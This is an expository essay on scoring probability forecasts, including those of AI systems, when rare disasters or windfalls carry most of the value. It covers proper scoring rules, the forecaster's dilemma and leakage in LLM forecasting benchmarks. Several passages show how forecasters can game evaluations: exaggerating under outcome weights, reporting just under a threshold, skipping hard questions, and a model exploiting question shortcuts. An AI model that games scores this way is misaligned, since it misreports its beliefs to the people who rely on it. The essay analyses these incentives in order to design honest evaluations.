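# Scoring AI judgment when rare, high-stakes cases carry most of the value

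## Forecasts, outcomes and honest scores

Forecast evaluation means comparing forecasts with what later happened to decide how far to trust a forecaster or which of two forecasters to use. The usual method scores each forecast by how close it came to the outcome, then averages the scores. This works well when the cases matter about equally, but badly when a handful matter far more than the rest.

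Suppose that every morning an AI system gives a town the probability of a flood in the next 24 hours. Over ten years it issues about 3,650 forecasts. The town floods on four of those days, and those four days do nearly all the harm. Similar systems exist. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) describes a Google model for densely populated areas in much of the world. According to Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?*, the model outputs the probability of a flash flood within 24 hours in a square of 20 by 20 kilometres. The Irish Times' *The most valuable thing we can give people is time* (2026) describes a Dublin system, built on a decade of city council data, that gives alerts up to 21 hours ahead. A town that relies on such a system needs to know whether it is any good and whether a rival would be better.

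### What a probability forecast commits the forecaster to

For a yes/no event such as a flood, the forecast is a probability p between 0 and 1, and the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a quantity such as tomorrow's peak river level, the forecast is a distribution F, where F(z) is the probability that the river peaks at or below level z. The chance that the water tops a three-metre wall is then 1 − F(3).

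A single outcome can rarely show whether a probability forecast was right or wrong. In teaching material from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2007), instructors asked their class whether a 10% chance of rain was a good forecast if it then rained. The question has no answer, because a forecaster who gives 10% expects rain on one such day in ten, and this may have been the day. A single day can refute only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. The evaluator therefore has to look at many forecasts together, and the town has plenty of forecasts but only four floods to check them against.

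The evaluator also has to know what happened, which can be hard to establish. Google's record of past floods comes from news reports. When Zlydenko and Cohen's team audited 100 alerts per continent, they found that many apparent false alarms were real floods missing from the record. The arithmetic below assumes a correct record.

### Scoring rules and honesty

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained that meteorologists had argued about checking forecasts for more than half a century, largely because they could not agree on "a scale of goodness". A scoring rule is a formula that provides such a scale. It turns a probability forecast and the outcome into a number, usually a penalty, so lower is better.

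Some plausible scoring formulas reward dishonest forecasts. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives an example in which the forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a flood is 0.2. If they report 0.2, their expected score is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. If they report 0.1, it rises to 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, and if they report zero, it rises to 0.80. Under this rule, anyone who thinks a disaster is less likely than not gets the highest expected score by reporting that it has no chance of happening.

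Brier's own formula, now called the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (p − y)². If the forecaster still believes the chance of a flood is 0.2 but reports 0.1, the penalty is 0.81 if the flood comes and 0.01 if it does not, so the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.17. The expected penalty is 0.16 for honestly reporting 0.2 and 0.20 for reporting 0.4.

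| Probability reported (belief is 0.2) | Expected payment under the naive rule (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.170 | 0.545 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.200 | 0.592 |

In general, if a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which the forecaster can't change. The second is the penalty for reporting something other than what the forecaster believes, and it is zero only when p = q.

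A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Let S(P, y) be the penalty for forecast P when y happens, and suppose the forecaster believes that y follows the distribution Q. The rule is proper if, under Q, the expected value of S(Q, y) is no greater than that of S(P, y) for every P. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. A rule that gives everyone zero is proper but not strictly proper, because all reports score the same. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Brier with being the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not game by misreporting their beliefs, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956. For a machine, "belief" can simply mean the distribution that best reflects the information it has.

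A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report honestly, so it encourages honesty when they care about their average score. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023) note in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for actuaries, that this incentive can fail in a contest with one prize, where a forecaster wants the best chance of beating everyone else and a bold misreport can improve that chance.

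### The log score and the CRPS

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened: −log p if the flood comes, −log(1 − p) if it does not. For a quantity it is −log f(y), where f is the forecast's probability density. It is also strictly proper, as the last column of the table illustrates, but it penalizes missed events much more heavily than the Brier score does when the forecast is near zero. If a flood follows a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98; if it follows a forecast of 0.01%, the Brier score is 0.9998, which is almost the same. The log score, with natural logarithms, is 4.6 in the first case and 9.2 in the second, and it is infinite if a flood follows a forecast of zero.

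An infinite penalty suits some uses better than others. It punishes a forecaster who rules out a catastrophe that then occurs, but one such case can outweigh all the others in an average. Metaculus avoids this by restricting yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so a forecaster who puts a disaster at one in 10,000 cannot enter that forecast.

For quantities, the main alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

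CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was at or below z and 0 otherwise, so the expression inside the integral is a Brier score for the yes/no question "will the river peak at or below z?". The CRPS adds up those Brier scores over every possible threshold. Suppose a forecast gives probability 0.7 to a peak of one metre, 0.2 to two metres and 0.1 to three. If the river peaks at three metres, the score is (0.7 − 0)² for the stretch between one and two metres plus (0.9 − 0)² for the stretch between two and three, or 1.30. If it peaks at one metre, the score is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10. The score is in the units of the outcome, here metres. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the CRPS is the most popular scoring rule in meteorology for such quantities.

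### Calibration and discrimination

A proper score measures both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 60% of the days with a 60% forecast should bring a flood. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently, whatever their calibration. The table shows three invented systems over the same 100 days in a very wet place, with 20 floods. Twelve of the floods came on the 20 days with the heaviest rain.

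| System | Forecast on the 20 wettest days (12 floods) | Forecast on the other 80 days (8 floods) | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Informed | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Alarmist | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The uninformed system is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which day to move the cars. The alarmist system distinguishes the dangerous days from the others exactly as well as the informed one, but it has the worst Brier score because every forecast is 0.3 too high. The columns are related by a decomposition that Fissler and colleagues set out for any consistent score, in which the average score equals the uncertainty of the outcome (0.16 here), plus miscalibration, minus discrimination.

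Miscalibration is much easier to repair than poor discrimination. Subtracting 0.3 from each of the alarmist system's forecasts gives the informed system's forecasts, whereas no relabelling can extract information from a constant 0.2. But the repair requires enough floods to reveal the error. It would also be a mistake to look only at discrimination, because *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that forecasts can separate the cases perfectly and still be uncalibrated. For example, a system could forecast 2% before every flood and 1% on every other day.

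### Heavy tails

So far every day has counted the same, but in the town some days matter more than others. The reason is usually a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are common enough for a few cases to dominate the total. The actuarial textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) describes this as normal in insurance, where a few large losses usually make up most of what insurers pay. For example, Adam Nayak's team at Columbia University found that eight storm events, all since 2004, account for more than half of the US federal flood insurance programme's claims to date, as reported in the Society for Risk Analysis' *Research Sheds Light on Why the National Flood Insurance Program* (2025).

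Statisticians often describe such tails with a power law, in which the probability of a loss greater than x falls roughly as x^(−α) for large x. A smaller value of α, the tail index, means a heavier tail. At α = 1, a loss ten times as large is only ten times as rare. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, and the average of a growing sample never settles because the next record loss can outweigh all earlier losses combined. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects estimates of α from 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents. Real losses are finite, but past averages are a poor guide to future totals when tails are this heavy.

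The tail also depends on what one measures. On the same scale, the estimates in *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025) work out at about 1.5 for the flow of a Texas river and 0.64 for daily flood insurance claims in that state. For Florida they are about 2.4 and 0.8, though the claims estimate is uncertain enough that the mean could be finite. Flood claims are thus much more extreme than river flows, so an evaluator who emphasises high water may still underweight the days with the largest claims.

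Heavy tails also complicate single-number forecasts. A forecaster does best to report the mean under a squared-error penalty and the median under an absolute-error penalty, and heavy tails can put the two far apart. In the flood data of *Parametric insurance for extreme risks* (2023), the mean damage is about 15 times the median.

### When the rare case is a success

The same structure appears when the extreme outcome is good. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) studied US startups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, and the best 6% produced about half of the gross return. At one large and successful firm, the scores partners gave companies when first investing had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual return multiple.

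AI systems now make judgments of this kind. In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on anonymised profiles of startup founders. DeepSeek-V3's precision, the share of its picks that succeeded, was more than six times the market's 1.9%. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) aims to have models choose which experiments to run. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model to pick the better of two research ideas. It was right 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for GPT-5. These are real gains, but precision counts every success equally, and accuracy counts every pair equally. Of Mule and colleagues' 869 test pairs, 494 were ideas about one standard deviation apart in benchmark performance and only 91 were about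 three apart. A laboratory looking for one idea valuable enough to make up for the rest would care most about the few pairs with large gaps.

An example from Kerr and colleagues shows how far the score for a forecasting error can diverge from its stakes. A project costs $110 and pays $10,000 if it works. At a 1% chance of success it loses $10 on average, and at 10% it gains $890. An adviser who says 1% when the truth is 10% therefore forgoes an expected $890, and the Brier penalty for the error is 0.09², or 0.0081. The penalty is the same for saying 50% when the truth is 59%, though that error would not change the decision.

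### The problem of emphasis

Two hypothetical systems forecast the town's floods over the ten years. The flat system gives a 0.1% chance every day, roughly the long-run frequency. The warning system gives 50% on eight days, including all four flood days, and 3% on the other 3,642. If the council puts up barriers whenever the forecast exceeds 10%, the warning system protects the town from every flood, with four needless alarms, while the flat system never protects it. Yet the flat system has the better average Brier score, 0.0011 against 0.0014. The warning system's total penalty is 2.0 points lower than the flat system's on the eight warning days but 3.3 points higher on the remaining days, because each 3% forecast adds a small penalty even though it is too low to make the council act. The log score ranks the systems the same way, 0.009 against 0.032.

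Both scores are strictly proper, so neither rewards dishonest forecasts. The warning system would have scored better under either one by giving honest, lower figures on the quiet days. But propriety only guarantees that a perfect forecaster scores best, and real forecasters are imperfect. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to fit the use.

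A scoring rule could therefore give the four flood days roughly the weight they have for the town, but it is hard to find one that still rewards forecasters most for reporting what they believe. Scoring only the flood days fails because a forecaster who knows that only those days count can do well by always predicting a flood. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

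## Why a score that counts only the disasters rewards false alarms

Suppose the town council averages the Brier score over the four flood days alone. The warning system, which gave 50% on each of them, scores 0.25, and the flat system, which gave 0.1%, scores 0.998. A system that gives 100% every morning beats both with a perfect score of 0, because the average leaves out the 3,646 false alarms it raises in ten years. Over all 3,650 days, its Brier score is 0.999, where the worst possible is 1.

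The council might compromise by counting every day but giving a flood day 100 times the weight of a dry one. Forecasters can still gain by exaggerating, and a little algebra shows by how much.

### How much exaggeration pays

Let p be the chance of a flood that the forecaster believes, r the chance they report, and w the weight on flood days. Dry days have a weight of 1. The expected Brier penalty is then

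wp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

With w = 1 this is lowest at r = p, so honesty pays. For other weights, setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best report, p*:

p* = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If disasters carry a weight w of 100, a forecaster who believes the chance of one is 1% does best to report 1/1.99, or about 50%. Their expected penalty is 0.98 if they report 1% and 0.50 if they report 50%. The odds of the best report are the honest odds multiplied by w.

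| Weight on flood days | Best report if belief is 0.1% | Best report if belief is 1% | Best report if belief is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.2% | 52.6% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 50.3% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| Only flood days count | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When dry days have no weight, the second term of the penalty disappears, which gives the last row. Anyone who thinks a flood is at all possible then gets the lowest expected penalty by calling it certain.

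These reports would mislead the council, which puts up its barriers when the forecast exceeds 10%. Under a weight of 100, a forecaster who wants the best expected score will report more than 10% whenever they believe the chance is above about 0.11%, so the barriers would go up on days the forecaster considers almost perfectly safe.

If the council knew that every forecaster exaggerated by this formula, it could divide the reported odds by 100 to recover the honest figures. But only some forecasters will exaggerate, and the weighted score gives them better scores than the honest ones. The warning system gave 50% on eight days, four of which brought floods. With a weight of 100, it received 101 penalty points for those eight forecasts. With the same information, it could have reported 99% on those days and received only 4. When only flood days count, every report is 100%, so the council can't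 recover the honest figures at all.

### The general result

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, extended the point to forecasts of quantities and to proper scores in general. Take any proper score S₀ and multiply it by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y. A forecaster who believes that y has density g, and who reports the distribution F, expects a penalty of

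∫ w(y) S₀(F, y) g(y) dy = c ∫ S₀(F, y) g*(y) dy

where c = ∫ w(z) g(z) dz and g*(y) = w(y) g(y) / c.

Dividing by c makes g* add up to one, so g* is a probability density. The right-hand side is c times the expected unweighted score of someone who believes g*. Since S₀ is proper, that person does best to report g*. The forecaster who believes g therefore also does best to report g*, which is their belief multiplied by the weight and rescaled. This report equals g only if the weight is the same for every outcome they consider possible.

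In the river example above, a forecaster gave probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to peaks of one, two and three metres. If an evaluator weights these outcomes 1, 2 and 10 to reflect the damage, multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.7, 0.4 and 1.0, which rescale to about 33%, 19% and 48%. The three-metre flood becomes the most likely outcome in the report, although the forecaster considers it a one-in-ten chance. Single-number forecasts shift too. The best forecast under ordinary squared error is the mean, 1.4 metres, but under squared error with these weights it is 2.1 metres.

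If the weight is 1 when the water tops the wall and 0 otherwise, a forecaster does best by reporting what they believe about the water's height given that it tops the wall. The chance that the wall holds doesn't affect that report. The score can therefore measure whether a forecaster knows how bad a flood would be, but not whether they know one is coming. Lerch and colleagues point out that this weight ranks forecasters exactly as discarding the other cases would, so the proof also covers the common practice of testing only on extremes.

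### How a perfect forecaster loses

Lerch and colleagues also demonstrated the problem on 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, μ, and an unpredictable part. Both are normally distributed around zero, with variances of one third and two thirds respectively, so the outcomes have a variance of 1. The perfect forecaster knows μ and predicts a normal distribution centred on it. The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run distribution and always predicts that. The extremist knows μ but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The researchers scored all three on every case, then only on outcomes above 1.64, the top 5%.

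| Average penalty | Perfect | Unconditional | Extremist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, all cases | 0.64 | 0.80 | 2.51 |
| Absolute error, top 5% | 1.35 | 2.04 | 1.16 |
| Squared error, all cases | 0.67 | 0.99 | 6.96 |
| Squared error, top 5% | 2.12 | 4.30 | 1.61 |
| CRPS, all cases | 0.46 | 0.57 | 2.05 |
| CRPS, top 5% | 0.96 | 1.48 | 0.79 |
| Log score, all cases | 1.22 | 1.42 | 5.90 |
| Log score, top 5% | 2.30 | 3.03 | 1.88 |

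The extremist scores by far the worst of the three forecasters on all cases but the best on the top 5%, whichever penalty one uses. The log score and the CRPS are both proper, so using a proper score does not prevent this misranking if the evaluator discards the ordinary cases. Threshold weighting, which builds the emphasis on extreme cases into the score, puts the perfect forecaster back in first place.

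The reversal occurs because most outcomes in the top 5% combine a fairly high μ with a large unforeseeable component. These outcomes, all above 1.64, average about 2.06. Only a third of the variance is foreseeable, so the perfect forecasts for these cases average a third of 2.06, or 0.69, which is nearly 1.4 too low. The extremist's forecasts average 3.19, which is only 1.1 too high. But across all the cases where the perfect forecaster predicts 1.5, the outcomes average 1.5. Grouping cases by forecast is therefore a fair way to check calibration, while grouping them by outcome makes even a perfect forecaster seem too cautious.

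The effect weakens as outcomes become more predictable. When Lerch and colleagues made the unforeseeable part small enough, the perfect forecaster also scored better on the extreme cases. If s is the unforeseeable share of the variance, the perfect forecaster's forecasts in the top 5% are too low by about 2.06s on average, and the extremist's are too high by 2.5 − 2.06s. Under squared error, the two score equally when s is about 0.61, a little below the two thirds in the simulation.

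That crossing point is for an extremist who adds 2.5 to every forecast, but a smaller addition would score better. Adding 2.06s minimises squared error in the top 5%. Even if nine tenths of the variance were foreseeable, so that s is 0.1, adding 0.2 to every forecast would improve the score. Exaggeration helps unless outcomes are perfectly predictable, but it helps much less for a flood a few hours away than for an earthquake.

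The same paper compared statistical models that forecast US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A flexible model, in which volatility changes over time, beat a simpler one with constant volatility in all eight comparisons, which covered both variables, two horizons and two scores. When the researchers counted only the roughly 10% of quarters with very low growth or very high inflation, the simpler model won all eight. On those quarters, every model also appeared to forecast inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

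Each restricted comparison uses only about ten quarters, so chance may partly explain the results. But the simpler models also generally gave wider ranges, and a forecaster who always gives a wide range will look good whenever something unusual happens. Comparing weather models only on record-breaking days can mislead in the same way.

### Blame and praise after the event

Courts and newspapers often take an interest in a forecast only after a disaster, which gives human experts a similar incentive to raise false alarms. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila, days after a panel of experts met there to discuss a series of small tremors. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists but not the official, and Italy's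 supreme court upheld both decisions (*Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, Physics Today, 2015).

According to Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, prosecutors accused the seven of assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring residents, though one headline of the time called this a trial "on earthquake prediction". A court can in principle judge those charges by what the panel knew at the time, but the case would hardly have been brought without the earthquake. Few people would prosecute a panel for reassuring residents about tremors that then died away, so an adviser who mainly wants to stay out of court should sound the alarm every time.

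Praise can reward false alarms in the same way. Lerch and colleagues note that economists who predicted the 2008 financial crisis gained a reputation for superior foresight. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters to argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarises the reasoning. Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who use all their information seldom predict them, while those who overreact to a signal predict them often. The people who correctly predict an extreme event therefore include a disproportionate number of overreactors.

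In the survey data, the analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed the actual figures by an average of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the others (Denrell, 2013, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*). Another economist was one of the few to predict a burst of high inflation, after visiting a jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for a $250 pair. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

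This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the data cover three years and the most striking figure concerns one man. Average error also counts every quarter equally, so it could undervalue a forecaster whose few hits gained more than all the misses lost, as with the startup investments described earlier. But we clearly can't tell skill from recklessness by counting hits without also counting the extreme calls that failed.

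### What a weight may depend on

The town can still give important cases more weight, as long as it sets the weight, and the forecaster knows it, before the forecast is made. The weight is then a constant for the forecaster, and multiplying a penalty by a positive constant doesn't change which report makes the penalty smallest. The table shows the best report under four kinds of weight for a forecaster who believes the chance of a flood is 30%.

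| What sets the weight | Weights in the example | Best report (belief is 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| People living in the flood zone | 100 in a large district, 1 in a small one | 30% |
| Whether a flood happens | 100 if it does, 1 if not | 97.7% |
| A river gauge read after the forecast | 10 if the river is high, 1 if not | 64.9% |
| The forecaster's own report | 10 if it is 10% or more, 1 if it is lower | Just under 10% |

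Weighting by population makes a mistake in the large district count 100 times as much, so a forecaster with limited time has good reason to study that district more closely, but no reason to report a probability for either district that differs from what they believe. The weight should be the number of people living in the flood zone, which doesn't depend on whether a flood happens. The number of people displaced is zero unless there is a flood, so weighting by it amounts to scoring only the disasters.

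Weighting days by the gauge reading is a milder form of weighting by the outcome, even though the reading comes before the flood. In the example, the forecaster reports at midnight, and someone reads the gauge at six. The river is high at six before 80% of floods and on 10% of the days without one. A day that ends in a flood therefore has an average weight of 8.2, and a day without one has an average weight of 1.9, which moves the best report from 30% to 65%. If a weight becomes known only after the forecast, it must carry no further information about what will happen, even if it is fixed before the outcome.

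A weight that depends on the forecaster's own report creates the opposite problem, too few alarms. The evaluator in the example gives serious warnings a weight of 10. A forecaster who believes the risk is 30% has an expected penalty of 2.1 for reporting 30%, but only 0.25 for reporting 9%, which avoids the higher weight. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting just under 10%, and the council, which acts only above 10%, doesn't put up its barriers. A forecaster who may decline to answer can also manipulate the weights by skipping questions that look hard, which gives them a weight of zero.

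### Test sets made from things that happened

Choosing which cases go into a test is also a form of weighting, since the chosen cases get a weight of one and the rest get zero. An evaluator can therefore use a sound scoring rule and still create the forecaster's dilemma through the choice of cases.

Suppose a company wants a model that spots AI agents about to do serious damage, and tests candidates on the logs of 200 past incidents. A model that flags every log catches all 200. Adding 200 harmless logs reveals that it flags those too, but the balanced test still distorts probabilities. If one log in 1,000 leads to an incident in actual use, the test gives incidents 999 times their natural weight relative to harmless logs. For a log with an average risk, 0.1%, a model would score best by reporting 50%.

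The company can correct for this if it knows how it picked the cases. Suppose it kept every incident and one in every 999 harmless logs. Counting each of those harmless logs 999 times restores the original balance, and honest reports score best again. These multipliers depend on the outcome, but they only cancel a selection that also depended on it. The correction fails if the company doesn't know how many harmless logs it left out, or if it never noticed some of the incidents.

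News reports produce a similar selection when researchers use them to test language models as forecasters. Waiting for events to resolve takes months, so some researchers ask a model to turn old articles into questions that someone could have asked beforehand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from one such dataset, a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. The answer is yes, though any sensible forecaster would have put the chance near zero before the event. Newspapers don't report that nobody found a body on a given block, so the question exists only because the event happened. An honest forecaster gets a terrible score on questions like this one, and a forecaster who knows how the researchers made the dataset should answer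 yes to them.

Paleka and colleagues tested how much such clues could help a model by training a small language model from 2021 on questions from this dataset, with no access to news. On yes/no questions, balanced so that guessing would give 50%, it was right more than 80% of the time. On questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%, it reached up to 80%. They then generated four-option questions with a newer model and better instructions, and the small model still got 55% right. They conclude that it was picking up shortcuts in the questions rather than forecasting. Some researchers add altered versions of each question, for which the answer is no. This helps balance the data, but the questions remain far more specific than anything a person would have asked in advance.

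Questions written before the event can have the same fault if researchers keep only those that have already resolved. Paleka and colleagues found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a benchmark of questions that had resolved by January 2024. The question could not have resolved to "no" before 2036, so its presence in the benchmark reveals that the answer is "yes". At least 3.8% of that benchmark's questions had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of another benchmark's questions were trivial for the same reason. This matters especially for catastrophes, since people often ask whether one will happen before some distant date. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the evaluator could by now have confirmed any of its possible answers.

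Open-ended questions avoid part of the problem. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 training questions from roughly 248,000 news articles, with short answers taken word for word from the text. One sample question asks who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. A model can't answer this by always saying yes. The team also removed clues to the answer from the wording, because without that step training made the model worse at forecasting. But the question still takes from its article the assumption that parliament will confirm somebody by that date. Like a score restricted to flood days, such questions test what will happen given that something does, and they give little practice in judging whether anything will happen at all.

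The cleaner method is to write the questions first and wait for the answers. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions around the start of October 2025, all due to resolve by the end of December. Many of these also started from news articles, but they were about events that had not yet happened. By January, 29.1% had resolved yes, close to the rate of roughly 30% on Metaculus. The agents rejected questions that looked poor, ambiguous or hard to resolve, but they did so before anyone knew the answers.

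This removes the reward for always predicting that something will happen, but it still leaves few disasters to score. Bosse and colleagues had planned to discard as too easy any question to which a simple forecaster gave a probability below 2% or above 98%, and kept these questions only because there were so few. An evaluator testing forecasts of one-in-a-thousand events would have to seek out questions about them and expect nearly all to resolve no.

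## Setting the weights for yes/no forecasts from the costs of error

Weighting by the outcome rewards exaggeration, but the score still has to reflect that missing a flood does more harm than a false alarm. We can do this by starting from the decisions people base on the forecast.

Suppose a precaution costs 5, whether or not an event happens, and prevents the loss of 1,000 that the event would cause. Without the precaution, the average loss is 1,000 times the probability of the event, so the precaution is worth taking when that probability is above 5/1,000, or 0.5%. In general, this decision threshold is C/L, the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace this model to a 1922 paper on weather warnings.

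If barriers stop only half the damage, L is halved and the threshold doubles. Fissler and colleagues give a more general formula, in which the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. These costs can include indirect ones, such as residents ignoring the next warning.

### The loss at one threshold

Someone with perfect foresight would pay 5 before each real event and nothing otherwise. Compared with that ideal, a needless precaution wastes 5 and a missed event costs an extra 995. Dividing both by the loss of 1,000 gives the elementary loss at threshold c:

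- S_c(p, y) = c if p > c and y = 0 (a needless precaution)
- S_c(p, y) = 1 − c if p ≤ c and y = 1 (a missed event)
- S_c(p, y) = 0 otherwise

This score is proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects a penalty of c(1 − q) for a report above the threshold c and (1 − c)q for a report below it. The first penalty is smaller exactly when q is above c, so an honest report always minimizes the expected penalty. But the score is not strictly proper, because all reports on the same side of the threshold score the same. With a threshold of 0.5%, for example, a report of 0.6% gets the same score as a report of 100%.

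A miss here is 199 times as bad as a false alarm. Weighting the score by that ratio when the event occurs would reward forecasters for overstating its probability. The elementary loss instead uses the ratio to set the threshold at 0.5%, which gives forecasters no reason to report a probability other than the one they believe.

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly with a cut-off of 50%. It uses the single threshold c = 0.5, which gives false positives and false negatives equal weight. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

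In an example from *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026), a system combines two estimates of the probability that an answer is faulty, then decides whether to send the answer to a human reviewer. In a simulation where the two estimates rested on independent evidence, four ways of combining them did equally well at a threshold of 0.5. Testing only at 0.5 would hide a difference that appeared at 0.2, where two of the four cost more than necessary, in one case 0.182 per answer against a possible minimum of 0.165.

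### Proper scores as sums over thresholds

Different people act at different thresholds, so an evaluator may want to add up the elementary losses at many of them, with a weight w(c) for each:

S(p, y) = ∫ S_c(p, y) w(c) dc, for c from 0 to 1

If w(c) is never negative, the sum is proper, because an honest report is best at every threshold. Conversely, subject to technical conditions, every proper score for yes/no events has this form, plus at most a term that the forecaster can't affect. Flores and colleagues credit Shuford, Albert and Massengill with the first version of this result, in 1966, and Mark Schervish with interpreting it in 1989 as a sum over decisions with different costs. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) builds a wider theory of statistical information from the elementary losses.

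Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing weights for the thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2. If the event happens after a forecast of p, the elementary loss is 1 − c at every threshold from p to 1, and the integral of 2(1 − c) over that range is (1 − p)². If the event doesn't happen, the integral of 2c from 0 to p is p².

The log score weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. It gives thresholds from 0.1% to 1% about as much total weight as those from 1% to 10%, whereas the Brier score gives the lower range a tenth as much as the higher one.

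These weights explain why the flat flood system, which gives 0.1% every day, had a better Brier score than the warning system, which gives 50% on eight days and 3% on the rest. The table shows each system's total elementary loss over the ten years for users with different thresholds.

| Decision threshold | Flat system | Warning system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5% | 4.0 | 18.2 |
| 2% | 3.9 | 72.9 |
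| 10% | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A user who trusts the warning system and has a threshold of 2% takes the precaution every day for ten years, because the system forecasts 3% even on quiet days. At the council's threshold of 10%, the warning system is nine times better than the flat system. The Brier score combines all thresholds. Those below 3% add 3.0 points more to the warning system's penalty than to the flat system's, and those above 3% add 1.8 points less. The flat system's lead therefore comes entirely from decisions with thresholds below 3%, which the council doesn't face.

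A Murphy diagram plots the average elementary loss at every threshold. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) recommends it because if one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster does better under every proper score, and the evaluator doesn't need to choose weights. In the paper's comparison of solar flare forecasts, the curve for the US weather agency NOAA was lower everywhere than the Korean Space Weather Agency's. The curves of the two flood systems cross, so their ranking depends on the weights.

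### Small probabilities under the Brier and log scores

The Brier and log scores both penalize overestimates of a rare event more than underestimates by the same factor. Suppose the true probability is 0.1%, and one forecaster reports 0.01% while another reports 1%. The table gives each report's regret, which is its expected penalty minus the expected penalty for reporting the true probability. The last two columns show the expected extra cost to someone who uses the report to decide whether to take a precaution against a loss of 1,000.

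| Report (truth is 0.1%) | Brier regret | Log regret | Extra cost if the precaution costs 5 | Extra cost if the precaution costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 | 4 | 0 |

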